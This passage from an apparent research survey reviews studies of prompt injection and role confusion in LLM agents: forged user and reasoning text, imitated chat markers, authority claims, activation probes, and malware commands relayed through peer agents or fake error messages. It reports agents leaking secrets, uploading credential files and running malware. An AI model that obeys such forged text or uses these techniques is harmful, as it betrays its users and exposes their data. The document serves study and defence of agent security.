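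The models didn't reliably follow the user's own instruction over a tool result either. When the two conflicted, gpt-oss-20b followed the user 77% of the time, but Qwen3-14B with reasoning off did so only 53% of the time. These figures suggest that some models distinguish only weakly between the two roles, and an attacker gains less from imitating the user when the model already gives tool results nearly the same weight. However, the tool in these tests returned configuration settings, which an agent might reasonably follow, so the figures don't show how often these models would obey a stranger's web page.

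In the Operator experiment, when tasks involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy placed first won less often in the real system message than under the same label in a user message. This happened in all 26 combinations, with differences from 6 to 49 percentage points. The system role itself might cause this, but so might the tool definitions, which the chat templates write into the system or developer message. Moving the policy to a user message therefore also moves it away from those definitions. In formatting tasks, which need no such tools, none of the 26 combinations showed the drop.

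The genuine role often gave the policy no advantage over text that merely claimed to be a policy. On Qwen models, the genuine role lowered the policy's success even when results were averaged over all five kinds of task. Because both versions used the same label, the experiment doesn't show that calling something a policy makes it powerful.

### Why an early policy loses on Qwen and wins on gpt-oss

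When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, Qwen 3 followed the policy in only 6% to 17% of cases, and Qwen 3.5 in 12% to 42%. When the policy was in gpt-oss's developer message, the 20B model followed it in 63% of conflicts and the 120B model in 76%.

When the user's line, the tool result and the saved note conflicted, Qwen 3 followed the later line 69% to 89% of the time across both orders. The gpt-oss models did so 51% and 58% of the time, so order alone influenced them much less. Laddha and colleagues suggest training as a likely reason, since OpenAI trained gpt-oss on an instruction hierarchy.

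A test with the policy placed last supports this explanation. gpt-oss followed the policy in about 88% of conflicts when it was in the real developer message, compared with 54% to 63% when the same labelled text was in a user message. Position and label were identical, so the difference of 25 percentage points or more came from the role. Most of the Qwen 3 models still usually failed to follow the policy when it came last, although they followed it more often than before, by 20 to 48 percentage points.

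The researchers also tried to predict the outcomes of conflicts among three or five instructions from the results for pairs. Using each line's source as well as its position improved the predictions for both gpt-oss models and for 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 combinations, but for only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 combinations. Qwen 3.5 therefore seems to take some account of the source, even though it rarely follows an early policy when instructions conflict.

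Training may not explain the whole difference, because the two families also use different chat formats and gpt-oss always reasons before it answers. Size is an unlikely explanation, since Qwen3.5-122B followed the policy about 36% of the time, less than half the rate for gpt-oss-120b. But gpt-oss often took no action, and if those replies count as failures to follow the policy, the rate falls to 51% for gpt-oss-120b and 35% for gpt-oss-20b. The rate also fell by 15 to 30 points when the instructions were part of realistic text, so even the models trained on the hierarchy were far from reliable.

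Reasoning helped most when the prompt stated the ranking explicitly. With numbered priorities, Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule in 76% of decided replies without reasoning and 95% with it. When failures to act counted as errors, no model kept even two priority levels in order in at least 95% of its usable replies. At most 3% of replies pointed out that the instructions conflicted, so a user would seldom learn that the agent had followed someone else's instructions.

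### Style against format

Every line in WhoWins correctly identifies its source. Edelman and colleagues instead gave models false cues and asked who had written the text. In their "Who Said What" test, a model reads a conversation and then answers whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. The model does not have to carry out any instruction, so reluctance to do something harmful cannot affect the score.

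One version tests misleading content. The researchers pasted the text of several consecutive messages from an ordinary conversation between a user and an agent into a single message, without fake markers, so a passage that a user wrote might appear inside a tool result. To answer correctly, the model must rely on the real message boundary and ignore what the passage sounds like.

The other version tests fake structure. The researchers filled the messages with random web text, so that style gave no clue to the author, and surrounded some of it with imitation role markers. They tried several marker styles on each model and kept the most effective one.

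Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never fooled by misleading content but failed on fake structure, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. A model that ignored one cue could still be fooled by the other, which helps explain why the forged conversations in the previous section worked on such different models.

The contrast may depend partly on the test. The results changed with the wording of the question, and Edelman and colleagues warn that a model may use a different mix of cues in other settings. Choosing the best imitation marker for each model also gave fake structure an advantage that misleading content didn't have. The models' answers still seem to reflect how they act. When the researchers asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B about the source of passages in agent tasks, the models misattributed the injections they had followed.

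Qwen3.5-27B provides better evidence that the two cues are separate. It answered every question about clean conversations correctly and every question about either kind of fake wrongly. The researchers then trained one copy on misleading content and another on fake markers, and tested both on examples they had held back:

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake markers |
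|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to ignore the cue it was trained on but remained almost completely vulnerable to the other. If a developer trains a model only on injections that sound like a user, good results on similar injections are therefore little evidence that the model will resist forged formatting.

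### The standing of a sender

An email's apparent sender can affect how a model responds, even when the model recognizes that the text is an email. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in simulated workplaces, using agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with access to a user's files, email and web pages. Each of the 120 test cases has an office with four or five colleagues and a conversation of 64 turns. The attacker's text appears only after more than 40 turns of normal work. It arrives in a skill file (a set of working instructions stored in the agent's workspace), in an email that seems to come from a colleague, or on a web page.

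An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the whole harmful action, such as putting protected data into a report. Each channel had 40 cases. The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority result.

| Model | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
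| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |

All five models were most vulnerable to skill files and least vulnerable to web pages. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the trust that agents place in each channel, which is plausible but unproven, because they developed different attacks for each one. The agent framework also matters. When they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a different framework, Nanobot, email attacks succeeded more often than skill-file attacks (62.5% versus 50%).

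Within email, the apparent sender seemed to make a large difference. Messages from a person directly responsible for the work did best, and those from a senior executive did less well. Agents were suspicious of automated addresses and always rejected requests from unknown ones. Wei and colleagues describe the most successful sender once as the team lead or direct manager and once as a colleague at the working level. They don't give success rates by sender. Their main example also varies the request, since the treasurer who succeeds makes a specific, routine one while the chief financial officer who fails makes a broad one. The ranking is therefore useful, but it doesn't measure the effect of a sender's standing.

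An experiment on names is better controlled. Wei and colleagues tested eight cases, each with five planted secrets that the attacker wanted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to disclose. In the normal version, the office records gave colleagues' names, which matched the senders of the emails. In the other version, job titles replaced all the names, while the attacker's request stayed the same. The agent leaked all 40 secrets in the version with names and 19 of the 40 in the version with titles. They conclude that the agent was matching the sender to a known colleague. However, removing every name may also have made the office less believable in other ways, and the experiment covered only eight cases and one model.

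Agents didn't accept every claim that came under a trusted name. When a familiar colleague's email gave a payment detail that contradicted the office files, the agent compared the sources, found that only the email disagreed, and flagged it as likely fraud. It accepted the false detail only when the researchers had also placed it in several other records. This checking offers some protection, because an outsider who can only send an email can't change those records. But it only tests whether the records agree, so if an attacker has corrupted enough of them, checking makes the false claim look better supported.

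The checks also depended on the attacker's phrasing. Of three similar web alerts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 challenged the two that gave it an order, calling one of them a prompt injection attack. It accepted the third, which stated a false finding as fact, and repeated the finding in a report. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a model may refuse a document's orders and still believe its claims, a weakness that the instruction hierarchy doesn't address.

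### Claims of authority

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, directly tested whether claimed authority affects what models believe. They asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the ones each model had answered correctly, adding a short note that supported a particular wrong answer. In one version, the note credited the answer to a verified source. In another, the user claimed to be an expert in the subject and fairly sure of the answer. Neither version included any evidence for the claim of authority.

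The "verified source" changed 45% to 88% of the correct answers to the wrong one in seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. The user's claim of expertise had a smaller effect on most models. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to neither. On the five open models, Kumar and Chopra also kept the wrong answer in the note the same while varying how strongly the note was attributed. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a verified source the most. A neutral factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9%, so extra text alone didn't cause the changes.

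The two notes differ in wording as well as source, since "fairly sure" sounds less certain than "verified". In another test on three open models, the prompt named the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim. The models still sided with the expert source more often than with the user, by 20 percentage points on Qwen3.5-27B, 34 on OLMo-3.1 and 50 on gpt-oss-20b, judging by the probabilities they gave to the right and wrong answers.

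The model can assign the message to the right role and still give a claim more weight because the text asserts authority. Better role tracking wouldn't prevent this kind of persuasion, because it doesn't depend on the model mistaking the message's role.

The evidence on bare claims of authority is mixed. Kumar and Chopra cite Mammen and colleagues, who found that false endorsements became more persuasive as the stated expertise rose, and Wang and colleagues, who found that stated expertise alone had little effect and that speaking in the first person mattered more. According to Laddha and colleagues, the 2026 conference version of *Control Illusion* found that attributing a requirement to a CEO within an ordinary user message influenced models more than the system role did. On AgentDojo, however, signing an injection with the user's name made it only marginally more effective.

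These results don't necessarily conflict. In the trivia and formatting tests, following the false authority has no downside and looks harmless. An AgentDojo injection contains a request for an action the user never mentioned, which a model may treat as suspicious regardless of the claimed source. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether a false claim from a "verified source" would change an agent's later actions, so their percentages can't be used as attack success rates.

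### How far the results apply to closed models

None of these experiments varies position and role separately on a current closed model. WhoWins covers only open models, partly because companies that host closed ones may add system prompts and process the input in ways that outsiders can't see. Its gpt-oss results are probably the best guide to OpenAI's closed models, since OpenAI has trained both kinds on a ranking of roles, but there are only two gpt-oss models. Qwen 3's strong bias toward later messages could easily be absent from Claude or GPT-5.4. *Control Illusion* tested closed models, but they date from 2024, when training on such a ranking was new.

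There is direct evidence that the other cues affect models. Imitated style and formatting can mislead GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash about who wrote a passage, to different degrees. Claims of verification change the factual answers of GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. A familiar colleague's name appears to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclose more, although this finding is based on the eight cases described above.

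A closed model's resistance to one of these cues doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't change its trivia answers for a supposed expert or a "verified source", yet on AgentDojo it obeyed forged user messages nearly as often as real ones. The tasks were very different, but its developer would not have found that weakness by testing only claimed authority.

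## Measurements inside models of who they take to be speaking

An agent that follows a planted instruction may have mistaken the text for its user's, or it may have recognised that the text came from someone else and obeyed it anyway. Its actions look the same in both cases. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Even before the model starts its reply, these activations carry information about how it has interpreted the text.

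Ye and colleagues used activations to test their theory of role confusion, in which text that passes as coming from a trusted role also gets that role's influence.

### Training a probe on role tags alone

The simplest probe for telling user messages from tool results is a classifier trained on activations from labelled conversations. It would be accurate but hard to interpret, because users mostly write questions and requests, and tools mostly return data. The classifier could therefore learn to detect questions without picking up the effect of the role tags, the markers and role word that the chat template puts around each message.

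Ye and colleagues separated the effect of tags from that of style by putting the same text in every type of tag. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five copies of each passage. They wrapped one copy in each of the tags for system messages, user messages, tool results, the assistant's answers and the model's reasoning. Because the copies contain the same words, a classifier can't tell them apart by subject or tone. Some templates put the answer after a block of reasoning, so the researchers added random filler to shift the other copies by a matching distance and keep the classifier from using position. The classifier can then distinguish the copies only by how the tags affect the activations of the words inside them.

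The probe is a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a token's activations into a probability for each role. The probability for the user role is the token's "Userness":

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

Here t is a token and h_t is its activations at one layer, usually in the middle of the network. "Toolness", "Systemness" and "CoTness" work the same way, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's reasoning. The scores below are averages over a passage.

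The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, the user's messages 3% and the answers 5%. When they deleted every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%, which suggests that the probe had not merely learned to detect tags. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

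The probe could not have learned the style of reasoning from its training text. Its high score on untagged reasoning therefore suggests that this style shifts the model's activations in the same direction as the reasoning tag does.

User text gave a similar result. Ye and colleagues ran 200 conversations containing messages from real people through four open models, once with the correct tags and once with tool tags around everything. The tool-tagged version imitates a stranger's request on a web page.

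| Model | Userness of user text in user tags | Userness of the same text in tool tags | Toolness of the same text in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Inside tool tags, Userness fell by only 3 to 12 points and stayed between 76% and 88%. It would have fallen to about zero if the tags alone determined who the model takes to be speaking. These percentages are the probe's readings, not the model's own confidence that a user is speaking.

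For system text, position seems to matter more than style. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input approached 100% Systemness, while a genuine system prompt placed 100 tokens in reached about 5%. That may help explain why system prompts lose influence as they get longer. But tags still affect behaviour late in the input. Laddha and colleagues found that gpt-oss followed a policy placed last far more often when it was in a real developer message than in a user message. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the probe didn't cover the developer role.

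### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could exploit a model's trust in its own reasoning. They had a second model write a paragraph that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request was allowed. They then placed the paragraph in a user message or on a web page.

In the web page experiment, an agent had to summarise a Wikipedia article. The page contained a hidden command, written as if by the user, to find a file of credentials and upload it to an outside site. One version contained only this command, and the other added the forged reasoning. The researchers ran each version on 100 pages and counted every attempt to upload the file, including failed ones. The plain command led to an attempt in 0–2% of runs on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. With the forged reasoning, the rate was between 56% and 70%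 on all the models. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent had noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but it then adopted the forged conclusion and uploaded the file.

A plausible argument might persuade a model even if the model attributed it to a stranger. To test this, Ye and colleagues returned to harmful requests in an ordinary chat and replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as that the request was allowed because the user was wearing a green shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%. If the models had been evaluating an outsider's argument, they should have rejected the absurd reasons more often, so the researchers concluded that the models treated the text as their own reasoning.

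They also kept the argument and removed the style. The second model rewrote each forgery in normal prose with the same justification, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, they removed features of the style one at a time:

| What the rewriting changed | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| The most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
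| The five most typical two-word phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped, fragmentary sentences | 42% | 26% |
| The whole style | 20% | 10% |

CoTness and attack success fell together, and replacing just one phrase cut attack success by 19 points. Details as small as a space can also affect CoTness. In gpt-oss-20b's format, the first word of a block of reasoning has no space before it, so the tokenizer gives it a different token from the same word in mid-sentence. Only the form without the space raised CoTness.

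The unaltered forgeries scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68% CoTness. Ye and colleagues describe the forgery as a caricature that the model finds more convincing than the real thing. They may be right, but the higher probe score may only mean that the forgery has a higher density of typical phrases.

Rewriting a paragraph in normal prose may also make it less persuasive, or more like jailbreaks in the model's training data. The absurd justifications make lost persuasiveness a less likely explanation, because their content was hardly persuasive to begin with, but they don't rule out the resemblance to jailbreaks.

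These success rates may also be out of date. The newest closed models in the experiment belong to the GPT-5 family of 2025, and Ye and colleagues expect further safety training to teach models to flag forged reasoning. They argue that such training would also make a model distrust its own reasoning if it can't tell that reasoning from an imitation.

### The same command in 212 wrappers

A better test keeps the attacker's words fixed and changes only the text around them. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 wrappers for a single command to upload a credentials file. 73 wrappers state in plain words who is speaking, 42 use message headers from other models' chat formats, 67 make small changes to such formats, and 30 give no information about the source. In each of 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the researchers picked a wrapper at random and placed the wrapped command in one of ten Wikipedia pages,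 also picked at random. They measured Userness only on the words of the command, before the model wrote anything.

The agent tried to upload the file in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness, and the rate rose almost steadily from group to group, to 70% in the highest. Wrappers that named the user as the source made up 24% of all wrappers but all of the top 5% by Userness. A plain claim about who was speaking therefore changed how the model represented the identical words that followed it.

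Perhaps naming the user simply makes a better attack, and Userness only records which wrappers do so. To check this, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts success from both:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the wrapper names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

Userness runs from 0 to 1, and wrappers that name the assistant are the baseline. Each increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, whichever role the wrapper names. Two wrappers that both name the user but differ in spacing or punctuation can have different Userness scores, and the one with the higher score tends to succeed more often.

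This experiment fills two gaps in the evidence on style. It uses the same command every time, so a better or worse argument can't explain the results. It also tests a stranger's text, written to look like the user's, inside a tool result. This is the usual threat to agents, while forged reasoning is less common.

This is still a correlation, and something else about the wrappers could raise both Userness and success. Several of the lowest-scoring wrappers present the command as the output of a tool or as a search term inside a tool call. A model may obey a command less often simply because the command looks like quoted data, whether or not the model tracks roles. The experiment also used only one command and one fairly small model.

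### Attempts to change the reading directly

If role confusion causes obedience, changing the model's internal representation of a role should change its behavior, even when the text stays the same. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find weaknesses), tested this in a LessWrong forum post. He rebuilt the forged-reasoning experiments on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card and found effects in the same direction. He then used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations as it runs, on 16 harmful requests.

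Steering along the probe's reasoning direction raised and lowered CoTness but hardly changed how often the attacks succeeded. This result can't show whether what the probe measures helps cause that success, because a control found that Mogford's steering method was too weak to change the model's decisions. In the control, he steered along the direction that separates successful attacks from refused ones, which should have changed the outcome. Steering the rewritten, mostly refused forgeries towards compliance instead lowered their success rate slightly, from 25% to 19%.

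He next tried activation patching, which replaces a passage's activations with those from another version of the text. Replacing the original forgeries' activations with those of the rewritten ones cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size had the same effect, so the experiment couldn't show that role was responsible.

Two of his other observations count somewhat against the theory. About 95% of the difference in activations between the original and rewritten forgeries lay outside the directions that the probe reads. And among forgeries in the same style, CoTness no longer predicted which would succeed. This second observation affects another result from Ye and colleagues, that the success rate rose from 9% to 90% as CoTness increased across 626 attempts. Those attempts mixed original and rewritten forgeries, so much of the rise may come from the difference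 the researchers had already shown between the two groups.

One of the paper's authors replied under Mogford's post, agreeing that the probe measures an effect of the model's reading of roles and doesn't locate its cause. The author also conceded that the style experiment is hard to interpret because rewriting changes many things at once, but defended the experiment with the 212 wrappers as causal evidence. The author argued that obedience can't have caused Userness, because the researchers measured Userness first. Any hidden third factor would have to vary with genuine role tags, respond to a false statement about who is speaking, and influence whether the model obeys. The author considers anything that does all three to be the model's sense of the role or a part of it.

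The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the wrappers affect obedience only through the model's sense of the speaker's role. A wrapper that makes a command look like quoted data could affect obedience in another way. The measurements fit the theory well, but nobody has yet isolated the internal variable it describes.

### Why training leaves the wrong cues in place

Edelman and colleagues ask why models would use unreliable cues when a two-layer transformer could track roles perfectly. To answer this, they first designed a small network by hand. Its first layer marks every role word that comes straight after the start of a message, and its second layer finds and reads the latest marked word. A setting between 0 and 1, called η (eta), controls how much a typed imitation of a start marker counts. At 0 the network ignores imitations and is always right, while at 1 it accepts the latest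 header, whether real or fake.

With other settings, the same network ignores headers and judges by vocabulary. It gives each word x a score:

ℓ(x) = log( D_u(x) / D_t(x) )

D_u(x) is how often the word occurs in user messages, and D_t(x) is how often it occurs in tool results. A word's score is positive if it is more common in user messages and negative if it is more common in tool results. The network averages the scores of nearby words and outputs "user" if the average is above zero.

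The table shows how the three rules perform when a tool result contains text in a user's vocabulary, a fake user header, or both.

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | User vocabulary | Fake header | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by vocabulary | Right | Fooled | Right | Fooled |
| Read the latest header, real or fake | Right | Right | Fooled | Fooled |
| Read the latest real header | Right | Right | Right | Right |

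All three rules are right on ordinary conversations, although the vocabulary rule needs enough typical words, so training on such conversations rewards them about equally. For η, Edelman and colleagues prove the stronger result that every value produces exactly the same numbers inside the network if the training data contain no imitation markers. Training on such data therefore creates no pressure to push η to zero.

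To see which cues models learn to use in training, the researchers trained tiny transformers on artificial conversations. User messages and tool results consist of random words from two different distributions. The assistant's words come from one distribution after a user message and another after a tool result, so the network must infer which role spoke last to predict them well. They judged which role it had inferred by checking which of the two assistant distributions its predictions were closer to.

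Training had three stages, modelled on those of real language models. The first imitated pretraining on web text. In 90% of the documents, the messages ran together with no markers, and in the other 10% they had role words and markers made of ordinary tokens. The second stage, instruction tuning, used clean conversations with real special tokens. By the end of it, the network tracked roles almost perfectly in clean conversations and ignored fake headers, but it mistook a tool result written in user vocabulary for a user message. Attacks that combined this vocabulary with a fake header also fooled it. Its attention, which shows which earlier tokens it draws on, was almost entirely on nearby content words.

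The third stage trained the network against attacks. In half the documents, some messages contained the other role's vocabulary, and the network had to respond according to the real role. It learned to do this, but fake headers, which it had previously ignored, now fooled it. The attack that combined both cues remained effective, with only a small drop in success. The training had taught the network to trust headers but had included no fake ones. The network's attention had moved from content words to the role words after start markers, and it did not distinguish real markers from fake ones.

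### What the Qwen experiment adds

Edelman and colleagues checked this account on a real language model by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen3.5-27B. They trained one copy on three forgeries that imitate content and the other on four that imitate markers. They then tested both with forgeries, tasks and a wording of the question that neither copy had seen. Each copy resisted only the kind of forgery it had trained on, but its success on new forgeries of that kind shows that it had learned more than a list of examples.

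This supports only part of the toy result. The tiny network got worse at resisting fake headers as it got better at resisting misleading content. Qwen already failed completely on fake markers before any fine-tuning, so it couldn't get worse, and the experiment can't show whether real models have the same trade-off.

### Style against structure

Ye and colleagues sometimes state their theory very strongly, writing that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's activations) and that style overrides tags. Other evidence supports a narrower claim. Edelman and colleagues found that fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash more often than misleading content did, which would not have happened if style always dominated.

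The results from the 212 wrappers also suggest this. The style of the command inside them stayed the same, but its Userness varied with the headers and labels around it, and the highest-scoring wrappers imitated chat formats. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their point about style applies to any cue the attacker controls, including position and plain declarations. The two papers largely agree on this broader claim.

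Real tags also have some effect, as Zhan and colleagues showed by comparing real and typed markers. Userness also dropped when tool tags replaced user tags. The early probes may underestimate this effect because Ye and colleagues trained them on single messages, whereas in use a tag appears among many others. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on whole artificial conversations filled with random tokens, and these probes identified spoofed text more reliably than probes based on the earlier method.

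### Misperceiving the source or disobeying the hierarchy

Ye and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is a failure of perception, in which the model assigns text to the wrong role and then behaves as that role requires. Work on conflicting instructions where nothing is forged shows that models can also fail in another way.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight open models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain prose, with one in the system message and the other in the user message. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message only 10% of the time. The researchers also put both instructions in one user message to measure how much the system role contributed. The system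 role lowered an instruction's success rate by 29 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and raised it by 45 points for Gemma-4-31B.

They then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token before the reply. The best probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, counting both outcomes equally. A classifier given only the pair of instructions, their wording style and which one was in the system message reached 80%. The activations therefore contain much information about the outcome beyond these surface features, even though the model nearly always follows the user's instruction.

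Edelman and colleagues cite this as evidence that models encode beliefs about the source of instructions, which seems to go too far. The probe detected which message the model would follow, not who was speaking. A model that is about to answer in JSON must represent that fact somewhere, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues say they expected high accuracy for this reason. On two other models, probes trained on one category of conflict averaged 50% and 56% accuracy on other categories, little or no better than chance. If those models had a general internal signal that the system message had prevailed, the probes should have transferred better.

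The steering experiment gives stronger evidence. Balp-Straffon and colleagues averaged the directions from four probes and added the result to the activations on four of the 41 pairs, which raised obedience to the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%. Steering along an accurate probe's direction can thus have little effect, so even a stronger version of Mogford's steering test might have failed along the probe's direction without refuting role confusion.

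Automatic scoring overrated some of the steered replies. In one example, the system message asked for the present tense and the user asked for the past. The steered model used the future tense, and the program that checked the tense counted this as following the system message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues excluded incoherent replies from their rates. Steering had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements of instructions they tested.

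*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) summarises a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues that gives more direct evidence of disobedience. The study examined 634 steps in which an agent had read an injection and a probe had detected the exposure in its activations. In 47.0% of them, the model recognised the risk in writing but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it didn't mention the risk. Failure to notice the risk can't explain the first group. But a model can recognise that a request is risky and still attribute it to the wrong person, so these figures don't measure how often it identified the source correctly.

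Gupta and Tembey also trained new role probes on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They presented 2,000 attacks to each model as external content inside a user message and compared their Systemness with that of 1,000 harmless texts. A randomly chosen successful attack had higher Systemness than a randomly chosen harmless text 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma, where 50% would mean no difference. For failed attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. By contrast, a detector trained only to detect the presence of an injection picked out the failed attacks more easily than the successful ones.

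These results fit the idea that a model often resists injections it recognises as injections and obeys those it represents as coming from a higher authority. Gupta and Tembey warn that wording, length and type of attack may also explain the difference. Of the 569 attacks that succeeded on Gemma, 234 had been strengthened with a passage presenting the instruction as authoritative, and such a passage might raise Systemness whether or not it affects obedience.

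The balance between the two failures probably depends on the attack. Forged conversations are designed to make a model misperceive who is speaking, and when Edelman and colleagues asked two models where such text came from, the models misattributed the injections that had fooled them. When a genuine system message conflicts with a genuine user message, neither imitates another role, though a model may still misread the roles from their position. Ye and colleagues took 160 such conflicts from the prompts of Geng and colleagues and used gpt-oss-20b's activations to predict whether it would follow the user. The ratio of Systemness to Userness correctly distinguished a conflict where the model followed the user from one where it followed the system message 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Role perception therefore seems to matter in these conflicts too, but it leaves much of the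 outcome unexplained.

All the probe measurements come from open models of modest size. Ye and colleagues probed four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Balp-Straffon and colleagues probed models with 7 to 20 billion. Larger models may represent roles differently. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system role made almost no difference to the smallest model's obedience, but raised it by 19 points in the next model and 45 in the largest. These results measure behaviour, and nobody has shown that the larger models also represent roles more accurately. Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models such as GPT-5, so the evidence for role confusion in them comes from how they respond to forged text.

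## Tests with forged agents, tools and memory

Most of the forgeries described so far imitate the user or the model's own reasoning. An agent also reads text from other agents, the tools it calls, and the notes it saved in earlier sessions. In a common arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator divides the user's request into parts and hands each one to a subagent with its own tools. An attacker who can forge text from another agent, a tool, or the saved notes may not need to imitate the user.

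### How text from components reaches a model

A subagent usually has no contact with the user, so it depends on the orchestrator for instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a downward chain of trust in which subagents carry out these instructions without checking them independently. The subagent returns its answer to the orchestrator, typically as a tool result. Such results officially have no authority, but the orchestrator has to use them to decide what to do next, especially when they report that a step has failed.

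A tool's description enters the model's context before the work starts, together with the other tool definitions, and the model has to rely on it to know how to call the tool. The tool's result enters after the call. Saved memory enters when the software copies old notes into the prompt or when the agent looks them up. The agent has good reason to rely on these notes, since they should record what the user wanted and what the agent has already done.

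An attacker can exploit this trust in three ways, and proof of the sender's identity helps against only one of them.

| Component | What the attacker does | Does proof of identity expose the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | Sends a message under the name of a component that did not send it | Yes |
| Malicious | Runs or takes over a real component, which sends the message under its own name | No |
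| Misled | Gives false text to an honest component, which passes it on | No |

### One malware request by three routes

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware on a virtual machine. In the direct test, a user asked an agent with terminal access to run the install command. In the document test, the researchers hid the request in white text in a document, which the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. In the peer test, a question-answering agent retrieved the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent with terminal access.

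The researchers wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each up to three times. They called a model vulnerable if the malware ran even once, which is a low bar. Their detailed results also show which of the 108 pairings of a model and a prompt succeeded on each route:

| Route | Vulnerable models | Successful pairings, all models | Four models most resistant to the direct request | Other 14 models |
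|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) | 6 of 24 | 74 of 84 |
| Poisoned document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) | 2 of 24 | 61 of 84 |
| Through a peer agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) | 18 of 24 | 70 of 84 |

The peer route raised the number of successes from 6 to 18 across Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4, the four models that best resisted the direct request. For the other 14 models, it worked slightly less often than asking directly. Selecting the four models for their resistance to the direct request exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

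Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy. They claim that their design isolates this trust as the only relevant factor, but the wording changed along with the source. The direct and document prompts surrounded the command with pushy text, such as a demand to run it immediately without asking for confirmation. The second agent in the peer test received only the bare command, and its system prompt told it that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations. A cleaner experiment would send the bare command to the same agent under the same system prompt, once from a user and once from a peer.

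A smaller test with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that models don't always obey their peers. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool meant only to check a network connection. The direct and document attacks still ran an extra command through this tool on all three models. The peer attack failed on all three, because the second agent took only the network address from the message and ignored the rest. The peer attack worked again when the researchers supplied a file-search tool that can also run other programs.

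No one forged an agent's identity in these tests. The first agent was genuine, and a document misled it into passing on the attacker's command.

### A false error message

In Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov's *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), the attacker disguises text as an error message from the computer. A user asks the system to open a file or web page. The agent that reads it finds a message that access is denied and that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The agent reports this to the orchestrator, whose job includes working around failures, and the orchestrator tells another agent to run the file. The code inside gives the attacker control of the machine.

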